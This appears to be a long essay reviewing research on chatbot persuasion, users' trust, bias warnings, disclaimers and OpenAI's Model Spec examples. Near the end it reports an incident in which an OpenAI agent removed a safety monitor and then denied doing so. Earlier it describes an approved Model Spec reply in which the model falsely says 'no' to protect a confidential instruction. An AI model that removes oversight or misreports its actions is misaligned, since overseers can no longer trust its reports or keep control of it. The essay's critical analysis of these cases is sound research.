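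The light warning reduced persuasion by 23 per cent of the control group's change, (1.20 − 0.93) / 1.20, and the heavy warning by 28 per cent, (1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at 9 to 35 per cent for the light warning and 16 to 40 per cent for the heavy one. The heavy warning's details about Altman reduced persuasion by only another 0.07 points, which could easily be chance.

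DiGiuseppe and Robison also counted full reversals, in which someone who strongly agreed with the misconception ended up not agreeing with it at all or choosing the economists' statement. Among these strong believers, 34.4 per cent fully reversed their view in the control group, compared with 22.1 per cent after the heavy warning, a relative drop of 36 per cent.

Even after the heavy warning, people changed their minds 72 per cent as much as the control group did. The true share may be smaller, because some of the change may not have been persuasion. The researchers picked people who agreed with a misconception, and people picked for a high answer tend to give a slightly lower one when asked again. Everyone in the experiment talked to the chatbot between answers, so the size of this drift is unknown. If it accounted for 0.20 points in each group, persuasion would have been 0.66 points after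 the heavy warning and 1.00 in the control group, making the true share 66 per cent.

The undirected notice had almost no effect, 0.03 points in the preprint of *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). Participants therefore reacted to the claim that the bias was against their own party, not to the mere mention of bias.

Their resistance didn't depend on a real slant in the model either. Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data leaned left, and Democrats read that it leaned right. The same model can't lean both ways overall, but the warnings reduced persuasion in both parties, with no significant difference between them. At least some of this distrust was unwarranted by the test of Jacovi and colleagues, because it changed while the system stayed the same.

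People also don't seem to have adjusted for the direction of the supposed bias. Suppose a Republican who favours rent control reads that ChatGPT leans left, and then hears it argue against rent control. The argument should be more credible because it goes against the alleged bias. But the warnings still worked when DiGiuseppe and Robison took account of whether the misconception fitted the person's party. The subgroups were small, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that people were resisting an opponent rather than correcting for a slant.

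To find out how the warned participants resisted, DiGiuseppe and Robison had another language model compare 2,010 transcripts in pairs and judge which participant was more argumentative and, in a separate run, which was more dismissive. They turned these verdicts into scores, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. People who had seen the heavy warning wrote more and argued more than the control group. They were not detectably more dismissive, although the scores for dismissiveness were less reliable. Their extra effort is evidence against the idea that the warning worked as a shortcut, letting people ignore a source they now thought biased.

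### Why noticing a slant may not help

In the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, people heard about a bias before they talked to the chatbot. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested what happens when a chatbot actually is biased and nobody tells the people using it. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, hidden instructions to make one version liberal and another conservative, and left a third neutral. The participants were 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans.

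In one task, participants played a mayor dividing a budget between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They chose an initial split, discussed it with the chatbot and then made a final decision. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 per cent of the budget and welfare by 2.7, and gave the money to public safety and veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot moved almost exactly the same amount the other way, adding 5.0 to education and 3.4 to welfare. Slanted chatbots also shifted opinions on obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. But on topics that liberals usually support, even the neutral chatbot, which had no instructions to take a side, moved people to the left, and the liberal one had no further effect.

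Fisher and colleagues found that 54 per cent of the people who used a slanted chatbot said afterwards that it was likely or definitely biased. These people's views did not shift significantly more or less than the others' did. This is weak evidence that noticing a slant gives no protection, because only about 100 people noticed and the researchers could not assign noticing at random. Some people may have recognised the slant because the chatbot had pushed them hard.

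Still, noticing a chatbot's slant might not be enough to resist it. The slanted and neutral chatbots used similar persuasive techniques but emphasised different subjects. The conservative one, for instance, talked more about the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans. Someone looking for false statements might find none and accept the argument without thinking about what the chatbot had left out.

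People may also need an existing opinion on a topic to resist a chatbot's arguments. Fisher and colleagues chose little-known topics so that participants would have few opinions about them. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) instead used US defence spending, which people already disagreed about. Liberals were more likely to resist a chatbot that argued for higher spending, often by bringing up social welfare or their opposition to war. Again, recognising the bias did little by itself. This fits DiGiuseppe and Robison's transcripts, in which participants resisted by defending views they already held.

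A slanted AI can also influence people without presenting an argument. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that tended to suggest text for one side. The assistant influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Whether people think the assistant is neutral probably matters less here, because the suggested words become part of their own post.

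### How both sets of results can be true

An AI label doesn't have to add credibility for an accusation to take some away. People may assume that any ordinary source, human or machine, is reasonably honest unless they have a reason to doubt it. A simple calculation shows how this would work. Suppose that someone thinks a claim has a 20 per cent chance of being true, so the odds are 1 to 4. A chatbot then offers convincing evidence for it. If the chatbot would certainly offer such evidence for a true claim, and would do so for a false one with probability *f*, the odds should change according to Bayes' rule:

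new odds = old odds × 1/*f*.

If *f* is 0.2, the odds rise to 5 to 4, a probability of 56 per cent. Changing the label from "human" to "AI" makes no difference if the person gives an AI and a human stranger the same *f*. A human expert might get a lower *f*, which would explain why that label made messages more persuasive in Goel's experiment. Now suppose that an accusation of bias raises *f* to 0.3, because a biased source might argue for its side whether or not the claim is true. The probability then rises only to 45 per cent, so the person moves 25 points instead of 36, or 28 per cent less. I chose these numbers to match the effect of the heavy warning, but they show that a modest increase in suspicion could produce an effect of that size.

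Much of an AI's persuasiveness still comes from the quality of its arguments. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 2.29 percentage points more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring its arguments to the individual added only 0.43 points. The source was always an AI, and the researchers assigned the instructions at random, so people's prior beliefs about AI can't explain why some instructions worked better. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, by Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), combined seven studies and found that language models and humans were about equally persuasive on average, although the results varied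 widely.

But content and credibility are hard to separate fully. Few people can check facts during a conversation, so the facts persuade them only if they trust the source not to invent or distort information. That trust is sometimes misplaced. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

The kind of suspicion seems to matter too. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some of their 3,208 American participants that language models can have motives beyond accuracy and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. The chatbot then tried to change participants' views on a political issue. The warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48 per cent, without significantly reducing trust in generative AI as a whole. Also telling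 participants which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference. The reduction was only about 2 points out of 100, compared with the equivalent of 8.5 points for DiGiuseppe and Robison's heavy warning, because Orchinik and Rand's chatbot persuaded people much less to begin with.

Orchinik and Rand's warning worked even though it did not name a party, while the undirected notice in the other experiment had no such effect. This is probably because the notice described bias as a flaw that companies were trying to fix, whereas the warning said that someone might be using the chatbot to influence the reader. People may already take a machine's flaws into account without considering that it could serve a hidden purpose.

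Distrust without such a purpose seems to have less effect. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* describes two experiments in which discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article. In *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026), people had less "human-like" trust in a model described as Chinese, but no less trust in its ability to function. They were no more resistant to its arguments, and how objective they thought it was did not explain how much their attitudes changed.

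### When resistance blocks a correction

Whether an accusation of bias protects people depends on what the AI is arguing for. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the AI argued for the consensus of economists, so the warnings mostly blocked corrections that people had good reason to accept. That reason was clearer for some topics than others. Evidence can test the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves, but whether the government should budget like a household is partly a question of policy. The researchers also let the model work out what the consensus was.

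People who saw the heavy warning were 0.20 standard deviations less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again, while their general trust in chatbots fell by only 0.10 standard deviations. People who believe a chatbot is hostile to their party may therefore also miss later corrections, particularly if politicians keep repeating the accusation.

The same resistance would be useful against a chatbot spreading falsehoods. Suppose that a warning reduces persuasion by 28 per cent whether the chatbot is right or wrong, and that true and false arguments are equally persuasive and equally important. The warning would improve people's beliefs overall only if the chatbot argued for falsehoods more than half the time. If the chatbot is usually right, the warning would have to weaken false arguments much more than true ones to improve beliefs. Neither study could test whether it does, because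 DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot always argued for the economists' view, and Orchinik and Rand used contested political issues with reasonable arguments on both sides. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning both the warning and whether the chatbot argues for a true or a false claim.

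## What do chatbots say about themselves, and what do users infer from it?

DiGiuseppe and Robison made ChatGPT less persuasive by telling people that it was biased. Chatbots also shape what people believe about them by what they say about their opinions and sources, and by how they write. Users may take these signals as evidence of what the chatbot is really like, but many result from a company's decisions about how its product should talk.

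### Who decides how a chatbot describes itself?

OpenAI publishes its decisions in the Model Spec, its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). On 29 October 2026, the company reorganised the document under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so the document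 is better evidence of what the company wants a chatbot to say than of what it actually says.

OpenAI writes the rules and trains the models. Developers, the firms that build products on those models, can direct their own applications within OpenAI's limits, and users can direct the model within the limits set by both. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version of the rules similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The October 2025 version, which gives many sample replies (OpenAI, 2025), is therefore still a useful guide to the company's approach, although particular examples may have changed.

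| Subject | What OpenAI asked of the model in October 2025 | Who could change the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Tell no lies, including white lies, and leave out nothing that would mislead | Developers and users, by explicit instruction |
| Neutrality | Take an objective point of view by default | Developers and users, by explicit instruction |
| Flattery | Don't change a factual answer to suit the user | Developers and users, by explicit instruction |
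| Uncertainty | Admit it when it should affect what the user does | Developers and users, even implicitly |
| Dependence | Support the user's ties to other people | Only OpenAI |
| Confidential instructions | Keep them private | Only OpenAI, though developers can permit disclosures |

Users can't always rely on what a chatbot says about itself. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and doesn't want customers to know. When a user asks whether Fred runs on GPT-4, the approved reply is "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." OpenAI warned developers that using a model to mislead people could break its usage policies, but it did not expect the model to enforce those policies in such cases.

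OpenAI also put confidentiality above honesty when a developer had explicitly marked an instruction as confidential. The model was to refuse rather than lie, but to lie outright rather than reveal the instruction. In a sample conversation, the model had a strictly confidential instruction not to use the word "delve". The user kept probing, then demanded a yes or no on whether the model had recently seen a phrase from that instruction, and OpenAI approved a false "no". OpenAI expected such cases to be extremely rare and to involve users trying to trick the model. The model was not to lie about instructions that were not explicitly confidential.

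The law requires less disclosure than this. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Fred's reply reveals that the speaker is a machine but conceals whose machine it is. The disclosure leaves users to rely on their own ideas of what machines are like.

Anthropic's equivalent document for its chatbot Claude is a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision may have widened the difference. Outsiders can check a rule more easily. For example, they can ask a model a hundred questions that invite a white lie and count the lies. To judge a model's character in a harder case, they would first have to agree on what an honest character would do. A good character might cope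 better with unforeseen situations, though. In either case, a company has chosen how it wants the model to present itself, so a chatbot's modest or candid manner is weak evidence that it is reliable.

### "I don't have any opinions"

OpenAI approved two replies for the model to give if a user asked whether it believed in affirmative action. One was "I don't have any opinions on that", followed by an offer to present different perspectives. The other began "I believe that it's a complex topic" and set out arguments on both sides. Taken literally, the first reply denies having any view and the second expresses one. OpenAI seems to have cared more about whether the model took a side than about which self-description was accurate.

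When a chatbot says it has no opinions, it supports the folk theory that a machine wants nothing and so has no reason to mislead. One of CNTI's interviewees said almost exactly this. But even a chatbot with no opinions can slant an answer through its choice of facts. OpenAI counted selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints among the ways a model could steer people.

The claim to have no opinions also hides the company's decisions about which questions deserve a neutral answer. OpenAI told its model not to take a stance on whether euthanasia should be legal, but to state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. It also told the model to follow the evidence on whether the Earth is flat, and to say that tall people should be allowed to play sports, rather than pretend that the question was complex. These choices are sensible, but a user who hears the claim may not realise that somebody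 had to decide where reasonable disagreement ends.

A developer could reverse the neutral default. In another sample, the developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. The approved reply to the same question then begins with "No", and "I don't have any opinions on that" counts as a violation. OpenAI acknowledged that the user might not know about the change. In ChatGPT itself, it wanted to stop outside parties from introducing biases that would undermine people's ability to form informed opinions. Users who find the model balanced in ChatGPT therefore can't assume it will be balanced in another firm's app. The theory that a chatbot speaks for its company is partly right here, but the company may be one whose name the user has barely noticed.

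Under the 2026 version of OpenAI's rulebook, the model should still approach questions objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks for a particular perspective. Newsroom America reports that the model should not infer such a request from what people seem to want to hear. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) connects this rule with growing criticism of chatbots that flatter their users. An outside audit would be much better evidence that the model follows the rule than the model's own claim to be neutral.

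Users might also test a chatbot's independence by asking it to criticise its maker. OpenAI wanted the model to comply, and marked as a violation any reply claiming that it couldn't criticise the company that created it. A user who receives a sharp critique may conclude that OpenAI has no influence over the answers, even though OpenAI chose to allow the critique. The user also can't tell much from it about how the chatbot would compare OpenAI's products with a rival's when nobody had asked it to take a side.

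### Speaking as "I"

Chatbots write in the first person, return greetings and accept thanks. OpenAI wanted its model to respond naturally to pleasantries without pretending to be human or to have feelings. If asked about its feelings or principles, the model could reply that it "loves humanity" or "is rooting for you". When a user confided that it was their favourite AI, the approved reply included "Your secret's safe with me!" and "it means a lot". The reply OpenAI marked as a violation explained that being a favourite doesn't mean much for a large language model.

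The rejected reply is cold, and most people would see the approved one as good manners. But a user who already half believes that the chatbot cares could take the warmth as confirmation. Users could also mistake the phrase about the secret for a promise of privacy. Whether a conversation stays private depends on how the company stores and uses it, not on the model.

Warm language encourages the folk theory that the chatbot is on the user's side, and a developer can request such language and hide the request from users. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop tells its customer service bot that it can't authorise refunds and should use empathetic language when turning customers down. The bot may tell customers about the first instruction but not the second. A disappointed customer may then take the bot's sympathy as a sign that it would help if it could, unaware that the shop told the bot to sound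 sympathetic.

OpenAI placed firmer limits on attachment than on warmth. Neither developers nor users could change its rule on real-world ties. A model could respond kindly to someone who was developing romantic feelings for it, but it could not claim a special connection or suggest that it understood them in a way nobody else did. If a user felt like giving up on their friends, the model was supposed to encourage them to talk to those friends or to someone else they trusted. It was also supposed to help people make major decisions without deciding for them. When a user asked whether to break up with a boyfriend, OpenAI rejected "Honestly? Yes" and approved a reply that asked when the user's feelings had begun to change. These rules may reduce emotional dependence, but a user who stays close to friends can still accept everything the chatbot says about factual subjects such as tax.

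In the experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Colombatto and colleagues, people who attributed more feelings to an AI did not accept more of its answers. But those experiments used factual questions, to which sympathy is irrelevant, so they are weaker evidence about personal advice, where a person may accept an answer because it seems to come from someone who cares.

Chen and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in their judgements about the mental abilities of language models. People who had watched any of the three videos about these models averaged 4.95 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.47 for those who had watched none. Their average ratings of the models' mental abilities hardly differed overall (2.51 with a video and 2.44 without). Watching a short explanation thus made people more confident in their views even when it did not change them, and it seems to have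 mattered little whether the video presented the models as machines or as companions. If a chatbot's account of itself has the same effect, a user could become more certain of a mistaken theory. However, the experiment tested narrated videos, and people may be more or less suspicious of a chatbot's own statements.

In October 2026 OpenAI retired most of its detailed guidance on style, so that the model would adapt more to each person's preferences. Mowshowitz objects that the company treated "love humanity", once a whole section, as a matter of style. The change could also strengthen what people already believe about what the chatbot is. Someone who likes a warm companion may get one, and someone who prefers terse answers may get something that seems more like a tool. Each would then have new evidence for their belief, although the same model wrote both sets of replies.

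### Confident tone and long explanations

A confident tone is informative if the speaker is less confident when likely to be wrong. OpenAI ranked the possible results of a question from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

This ranking alone does not determine how often a chatbot should hedge. Suppose developers score the five results 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and an answer has probability *p* of being right. A confident answer then scores 4*p* on average, a hedged answer scores 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, and no answer scores 2. Hedging never scores higher than both alternatives, because a confident answer scores best when *p* is above one half and no answer scores best when *p* is below it.

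Now suppose a confident wrong answer scores −4 instead of 0. The order of the five results is the same, but a confident answer earns 4*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 4. Hedging is now the best choice whenever *p* is between 50 and 83 per cent. A chatbot that never hedges and one that hedges often could therefore both follow OpenAI's ranking, depending on how heavily the developer penalises confident errors. Users can't see that penalty from the ranking. OpenAI did ask for more explicit doubt where a mistake could cause serious harm, which amounts to a heavier penalty on medical questions than on trivia.

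Users who hear the same assured tone throughout may connect it with the folk theory that computers calculate and are therefore exact. Precise figures strengthen this impression. In an example about how many large animal species died out in the last ice age, OpenAI approved "over 100" and "100-150" but rejected 127. The rejected figure looks like the result of a count, but a reader can't tell from the number whether anyone counted.

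OpenAI also told the model to leave out any inessential detail it was unsure of. This removes some errors, but the reader doesn't see what the model left out. An answer that covers four solid points and omits two doubtful ones looks the same as an answer on a subject with only four points to make. The text can therefore seem more certain and complete than the model's knowledge warrants.

Words that express doubt can make a chatbot seem more human. OpenAI preferred conversational phrases such as "I think" and "I believe" to percentages, unless someone asked for numbers. A reader may take "I believe" as a sign of uncertainty, as OpenAI intended, or as a sign that the chatbot has beliefs. The phrase helps readers judge an answer only if the model uses it more often when it is wrong.

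Long explanations can mislead in a similar way, because people may take length as a sign of care or wide reading. Suppose a chatbot is right 70 per cent of the time, and a user assumes it writes long explanations twice as often when it is right as when it is wrong. A long explanation would then double the user's odds that the answer is right, from 7:3 to 14:3, and raise their confidence from 70 to 82 per cent. If the chatbot in fact writes long explanations equally often for right and wrong answers, length is no evidence that an answer is right, and the user's confidence should stay at 70 per cent.

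An explanation can still help a reader who examines it, since they may notice a wrong step in a calculation or a contradiction like those in the replies that Chen and colleagues showed their participants. A reader who only sees that there is an explanation gets no such protection. Long explanations also encourage the belief that the chatbot has read everything, because a long, orderly account looks like the work of someone who has studied the subject.

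### What a citation adds

Citations are the clearest support for the folk theory that a chatbot looks things up, and sometimes the theory is right. OpenAI wanted its model to search the web when its knowledge was likely to be out of date. In OpenAI's example, a question about the population of Paraguay, the approved reply gave approximately 6,972,807 as of 8 January 2025 and cited the website Worldometer, based on United Nations data. OpenAI rejected a reply that gave the 2022 census figure of 6,109,644 because it was probably out of date.

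The approved figure is 14 per cent higher than the rejected one. Paraguay's population is very unlikely to have grown by that much in little more than two years, so most of the gap must come from a disagreement between the sources. A user who saw only the approved reply would have a date, a seven-digit figure and a named source, but would not know that the census had counted some 863,000 fewer people. A better reply would have given both figures and explained that they conflict.

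Opening the link would not have revealed this problem, because the page would have matched the answer. Users can catch an invented reference or a garbled summary by following links, but not an accurate summary of only one side of a dispute.

Researchers could adapt the test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed for warranted trust to measure the effect of citations. They could show people the same answers with the same number of links, and secretly vary whether the linked pages support the answers. If people trusted the unsupported answers just as much, their trust would depend on the presence of links rather than on what the linked pages say. The researchers should also record who opened the links, since people who read the pages might become more discerning while the others only became more trusting.

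### Can a chatbot explain its own answers?

People often ask a chatbot why it made a mistake. It may apologize and give a plausible cause, such as having misread the question or relied on old information. The chatbot produces this explanation the same way it produced the original answer, by predicting text that fits the conversation. It can draw on the text of the conversation, including its original answer, but that text doesn't record the calculations behind the answer. The explanation may be correct, but its fluency isn't evidence of that.

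Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but users can't always see it. In October 2025 OpenAI listed hidden reasoning among the things the model should not disclose without permission. A user who asks for the real reason behind an answer may therefore get a new explanation instead of the original reasoning. Written reasoning can also leave out influences on the answer, such as a leaning the model picked up from its training text.

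What a chatbot says about its own nature may also reflect its maker's preferences. OpenAI rejected both "No, I am not conscious" and "Yes, I am conscious" as answers, and wanted the model to treat the question as open. The company called this "a practical choice we made as the default behavior" and believed it reflected the scientific consensus. The choice is reasonable, but a model trained to follow it would express uncertainty whether or not it could examine itself. The reply OpenAI approved also described a language model as having "gone through lots of sources to learn all kinds of things". That is a fair summary for a layperson, but it also fits the theory that a chatbot can be trusted because it has read everything.

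Users can check some self-reports more easily than others. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on the German technology site KIberblick, describes OpenAI's new rules on memory, the information a chatbot carries over from earlier conversations. Under these rules, the model should distinguish what a user told it from what it inferred. It should not claim to have saved, deleted or forgotten something unless it knows that it has. If users ask how it used their information, it should answer fully and accurately. Where a product lists saved memories, users can check whether the chatbot really deleted a fact.

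KIberblick suggests that people test the new rules by asking the model why it personalised an answer. This would show whether the model gives an explanation, but not whether the explanation is true. Suppose a chatbot recommends a quiet hotel and says it did so because the user had mentioned sleeping badly. The user could switch memory off and ask the same question several times, since replies vary by chance. If the chatbot still recommended quiet hotels just as often, the remembered fact probably made little difference, even if the explanation sounded sensible.

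Researchers can use the same approach to test whether a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks. They could ask it to predict how its answers would change if they changed some detail of a question, then change the detail and check. They could also give a second model the same examples of the first model's past answers and ask it for predictions. If the second model predicted equally well, the first would have shown only that it could interpret its own answers as an outsider would. If the first did clearly better, that would be evidence that it had some access to the causes of its behaviour.

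Motives are harder to check. Someone who asks a chatbot whether it is trying to sell something may receive a sincere-sounding denial. That denial could be accurate, what the model's training text makes likely, or the result of a developer's instruction. OpenAI's rules limited this kind of quiet manipulation by requiring the model to acknowledge the conflict in broad terms when a developer's instructions materially changed an answer in a way that would mislead the user. The model did not have to do so if the developer had explicitly marked the instructions as confidential, which exempted the cases in which a company particularly wanted to hide something.

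Models can also give false reports of their own actions. Constantin notes that, a week before the new Model Spec appeared, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks using software) had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. This incident alone doesn't show how common such denials are, or whether the agent was concealing what it had done or had no usable record of it. Either way, anyone who relied on the agent's word would have believed that the monitor was still in place.

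## Do warnings make people more discerning or only more suspicious?

Many chatbots carry a permanent notice about their own errors. ChatGPT's reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." This is true, but the same notice appears beside right and wrong answers, so readers can't use it to decide which ones to doubt. It can help only by prompting people to look for errors they would otherwise have missed.

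### What general suspicion costs

The user in the earlier example disagrees with an AI on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 70 of them. Without a warning, the user accepts nine in ten of the AI's right answers and nine in ten of its wrong ones. A warning could make the user accept fewer answers of both kinds, or only fewer of the wrong ones.

| User | Switches when the AI is right (of 70) | Switches when the AI is wrong (of 30) | Discernment (percentage points) | Right answers |
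|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 63 | 27 | 0 | 66 |
| More suspicious | 35 | 15 | 0 | 50 |
| More discerning | 63 | 9 | 60 | 84 |

The suspicious user adopts 15 wrong answers instead of 27, a fall of 44 per cent, but also rejects 28 right answers that they would have adopted without the warning. Overall, the user ends up with 16 fewer right answers. Researchers who tested the warning only on the AI's errors would miss this loss and call the warning a success.

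Most real warnings probably fall somewhere between these two cases. Suppose a warning lowers acceptance of right answers by *x* percentage points and of wrong answers by *y*, and the AI is right in a share *p* of disagreements. The user ends up with more right answers only if

*y* × (1 − *p*) > *x* × *p*.

When *p* is 0.7, *y* has to be more than 2.3 times as large as *x*, and when *p* is 0.9, more than nine times as large. A warning therefore has to be more selective when the AI is more reliable, and a notice that did some good in 2023 could do harm if shown with a more reliable model.

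This counts all mistakes as equally bad. Someone asking about a drug dose might sensibly reject several right answers to avoid accepting one wrong one. In the example, the blanket warning is worth having if accepting a wrong answer does more than 2.3 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

The calculation also assumes that people who reject the AI's answer keep their own. The suspicious user rejects the AI's answer to 50 questions and gets only 15 of them right. If the user looked up all 50 and found the right answer each time, the total would be 35 + 50 = 85, slightly more than the discerning user gets, though this would take 50 searches. Suspicion is mostly wasted unless it leads people to check the answer instead of returning to their first guess.

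*The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied 199 people using a chatbot to search for information. Those with more trust did better when the chatbot's answer was right and worse when it was wrong. Lowering everyone's trust would probably have improved results when the chatbot was wrong but worsened them when it was right.

### Does the standard notice do anything?

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's own warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student diagnosed three invented patients, choosing between two conditions, and then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct. Students changed their diagnosis 15.3 per cent of the time without the warning and 15.9 per cent with it.

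The title is stronger than the evidence. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the notice could have roughly halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them. The students were also reluctant to switch, so there was little switching for a warning to reduce. Kıyak and colleagues deliberately made every case ambiguous, so neither diagnosis was clearly an error and the trial could not show whether the notice made students more discerning. The notice may have prompted more careful thought. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60 per cent of those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51 per cent of the others, but the difference narrowly missed significance.

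The same notice did no better with a misleading article. In the first experiment of *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Americans read a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. Some then saw ChatGPT's notice. It did not significantly change their trust in AI-generated information or their agreement with the article's claims. The evidence of no effect was moderately strong for agreement but weak for trust.

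One possible reason is that people don't take in such notices. Two German experiments published in 2026 bear on this. In the first, run in October 2023, 508 adults imagined a friend who wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. They read a conversation in which a chatbot called ChatAI explained what the particles do and whether they are risky. Half first saw a notice that ChatAI's data sources were unknown, so the quality of its information might suffer.

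The notice did not significantly change how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, by about 0.2 standard deviations, but the researchers had decided in advance to disregard any effect smaller than about 0.3. People's existing attitudes to chatbots mattered far more. Fifty-five per cent of participants answered incorrectly when asked whether they had been told about ChatAI's data sources. But excluding them made no substantial difference to the results, so inattention can't be the whole explanation.

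All of ChatAI's information was correct. If the notice had lowered its credibility, people would have believed less true information, and the experiment could not have shown whether they would also have believed less false information. The lack of an effect is therefore disappointing only if one assumes that less trust is better.

The second German experiment, with 1,059 new participants in February 2024, suggests that a warning had little to correct because people didn't have much faith in a machine's objectivity to begin with. Participants read the same information, attributed either to ChatAI or to a human scientist. The researchers expected the chatbot to seem more objective, as the machine heuristic predicts, but people rated the scientist as more objective. They also rated the scientist higher on trustworthiness (5.64 against 5.11 on a seven-point scale) and credibility (5.38 against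 4.96). Differences in perceived objectivity statistically accounted for most of the gap in trustworthiness and nearly all of the gap in credibility, though the influence may also run the other way, with trust making the scientist seem more objective.

The researchers also varied whether the text appeared all at once or gradually, with typing indicators. The gradual version seemed more objective regardless of the source, and the difference was about twice the size of the notice's effect in the first experiment. The animation seems to have raised perceived objectivity more than an explicit statement about data quality lowered it. By the test of Jacovi and colleagues, this increase was unwarranted because the words were the same.

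### Asking people whether a warning worked

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) reports a small exploratory survey of 52 people, who rated short passages of advice about finance, medicine and AI and said how much the disclaimers influenced them. Some passages had a disclaimer at the top or the end, and others had none. Placement made no significant difference to how much influence people reported.

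The most useful result is that people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 on a five-point scale even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 when there was one. People evidently can't report this influence accurately, or they answer the question as if it meant something else. The low ratings for banners at the top of AI passages therefore can't support Todkar's conclusion that users have learned to ignore those banners.

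One of Todkar's respondents said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in it. Users can therefore take a warning as a sign of honesty. That inference would be reasonable if the AI displayed the warning only when it had reason for doubt, but a fixed notice is not evidence that the AI can recognise its own mistakes, because the company displays it regardless. We don't know how common this reaction is, since Todkar's survey was small and found no significant effect of disclaimer placement.

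People may also stop noticing a warning that is usually followed by a correct answer. Warnings inside the answer might stand out more, but they have become rarer in medicine. AuntMinnie's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* reports that between 2022 and 2025, language models became significantly less likely to state that they were not licensed professionals and could not replace one. Fewer disclaimers could be an improvement if the models kept them for their least reliable answers, but the overall decline doesn't show whether they did.

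### A disclaimer that may have improved discernment

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) ran one of the few tests that measured acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. They gave 400 Americans two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count by eye. Participants answered alone, read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again, earning a small bonus for right answers. Half of the advice was wrong.

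One group's advice ended with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information" and said that the AI might not know the full context. In another group's advice, the words the model was least certain about were highlighted in red or pink. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the logic questions when it differed from their own.

| Advice | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Discernment (percentage points) |
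|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |

The disclaimer lowered acceptance of wrong advice by 12 points without lowering acceptance of right advice. Highlighting lowered acceptance of wrong advice by 18 points and of right advice by 14, which is close to general suspicion. If people switched at these rates in the example of 100 disagreements, they would end with about 59 right answers after plain advice, 66 or 67 with the disclaimer and 55 with highlighting. Someone who switched every time would get 70, more than any of the three groups.

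The disclaimer was less successful when people estimated the number of jellybeans in a jar from a photograph. It lowered acceptance of helpful advice from 80 to 74 per cent and of unhelpful advice from 61 to 53 per cent, where acceptance meant moving more than half the distance towards the AI's number. Neither change was significant. The likely reason is that people can find the flaw in a logical argument by rereading it, but they can't tell whether a jar holds 700 jellybeans or 850 by looking at a photograph more carefully. A reminder to verify can only improve discernment if people have some way to verify. Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult outside sources, so they could only think again.

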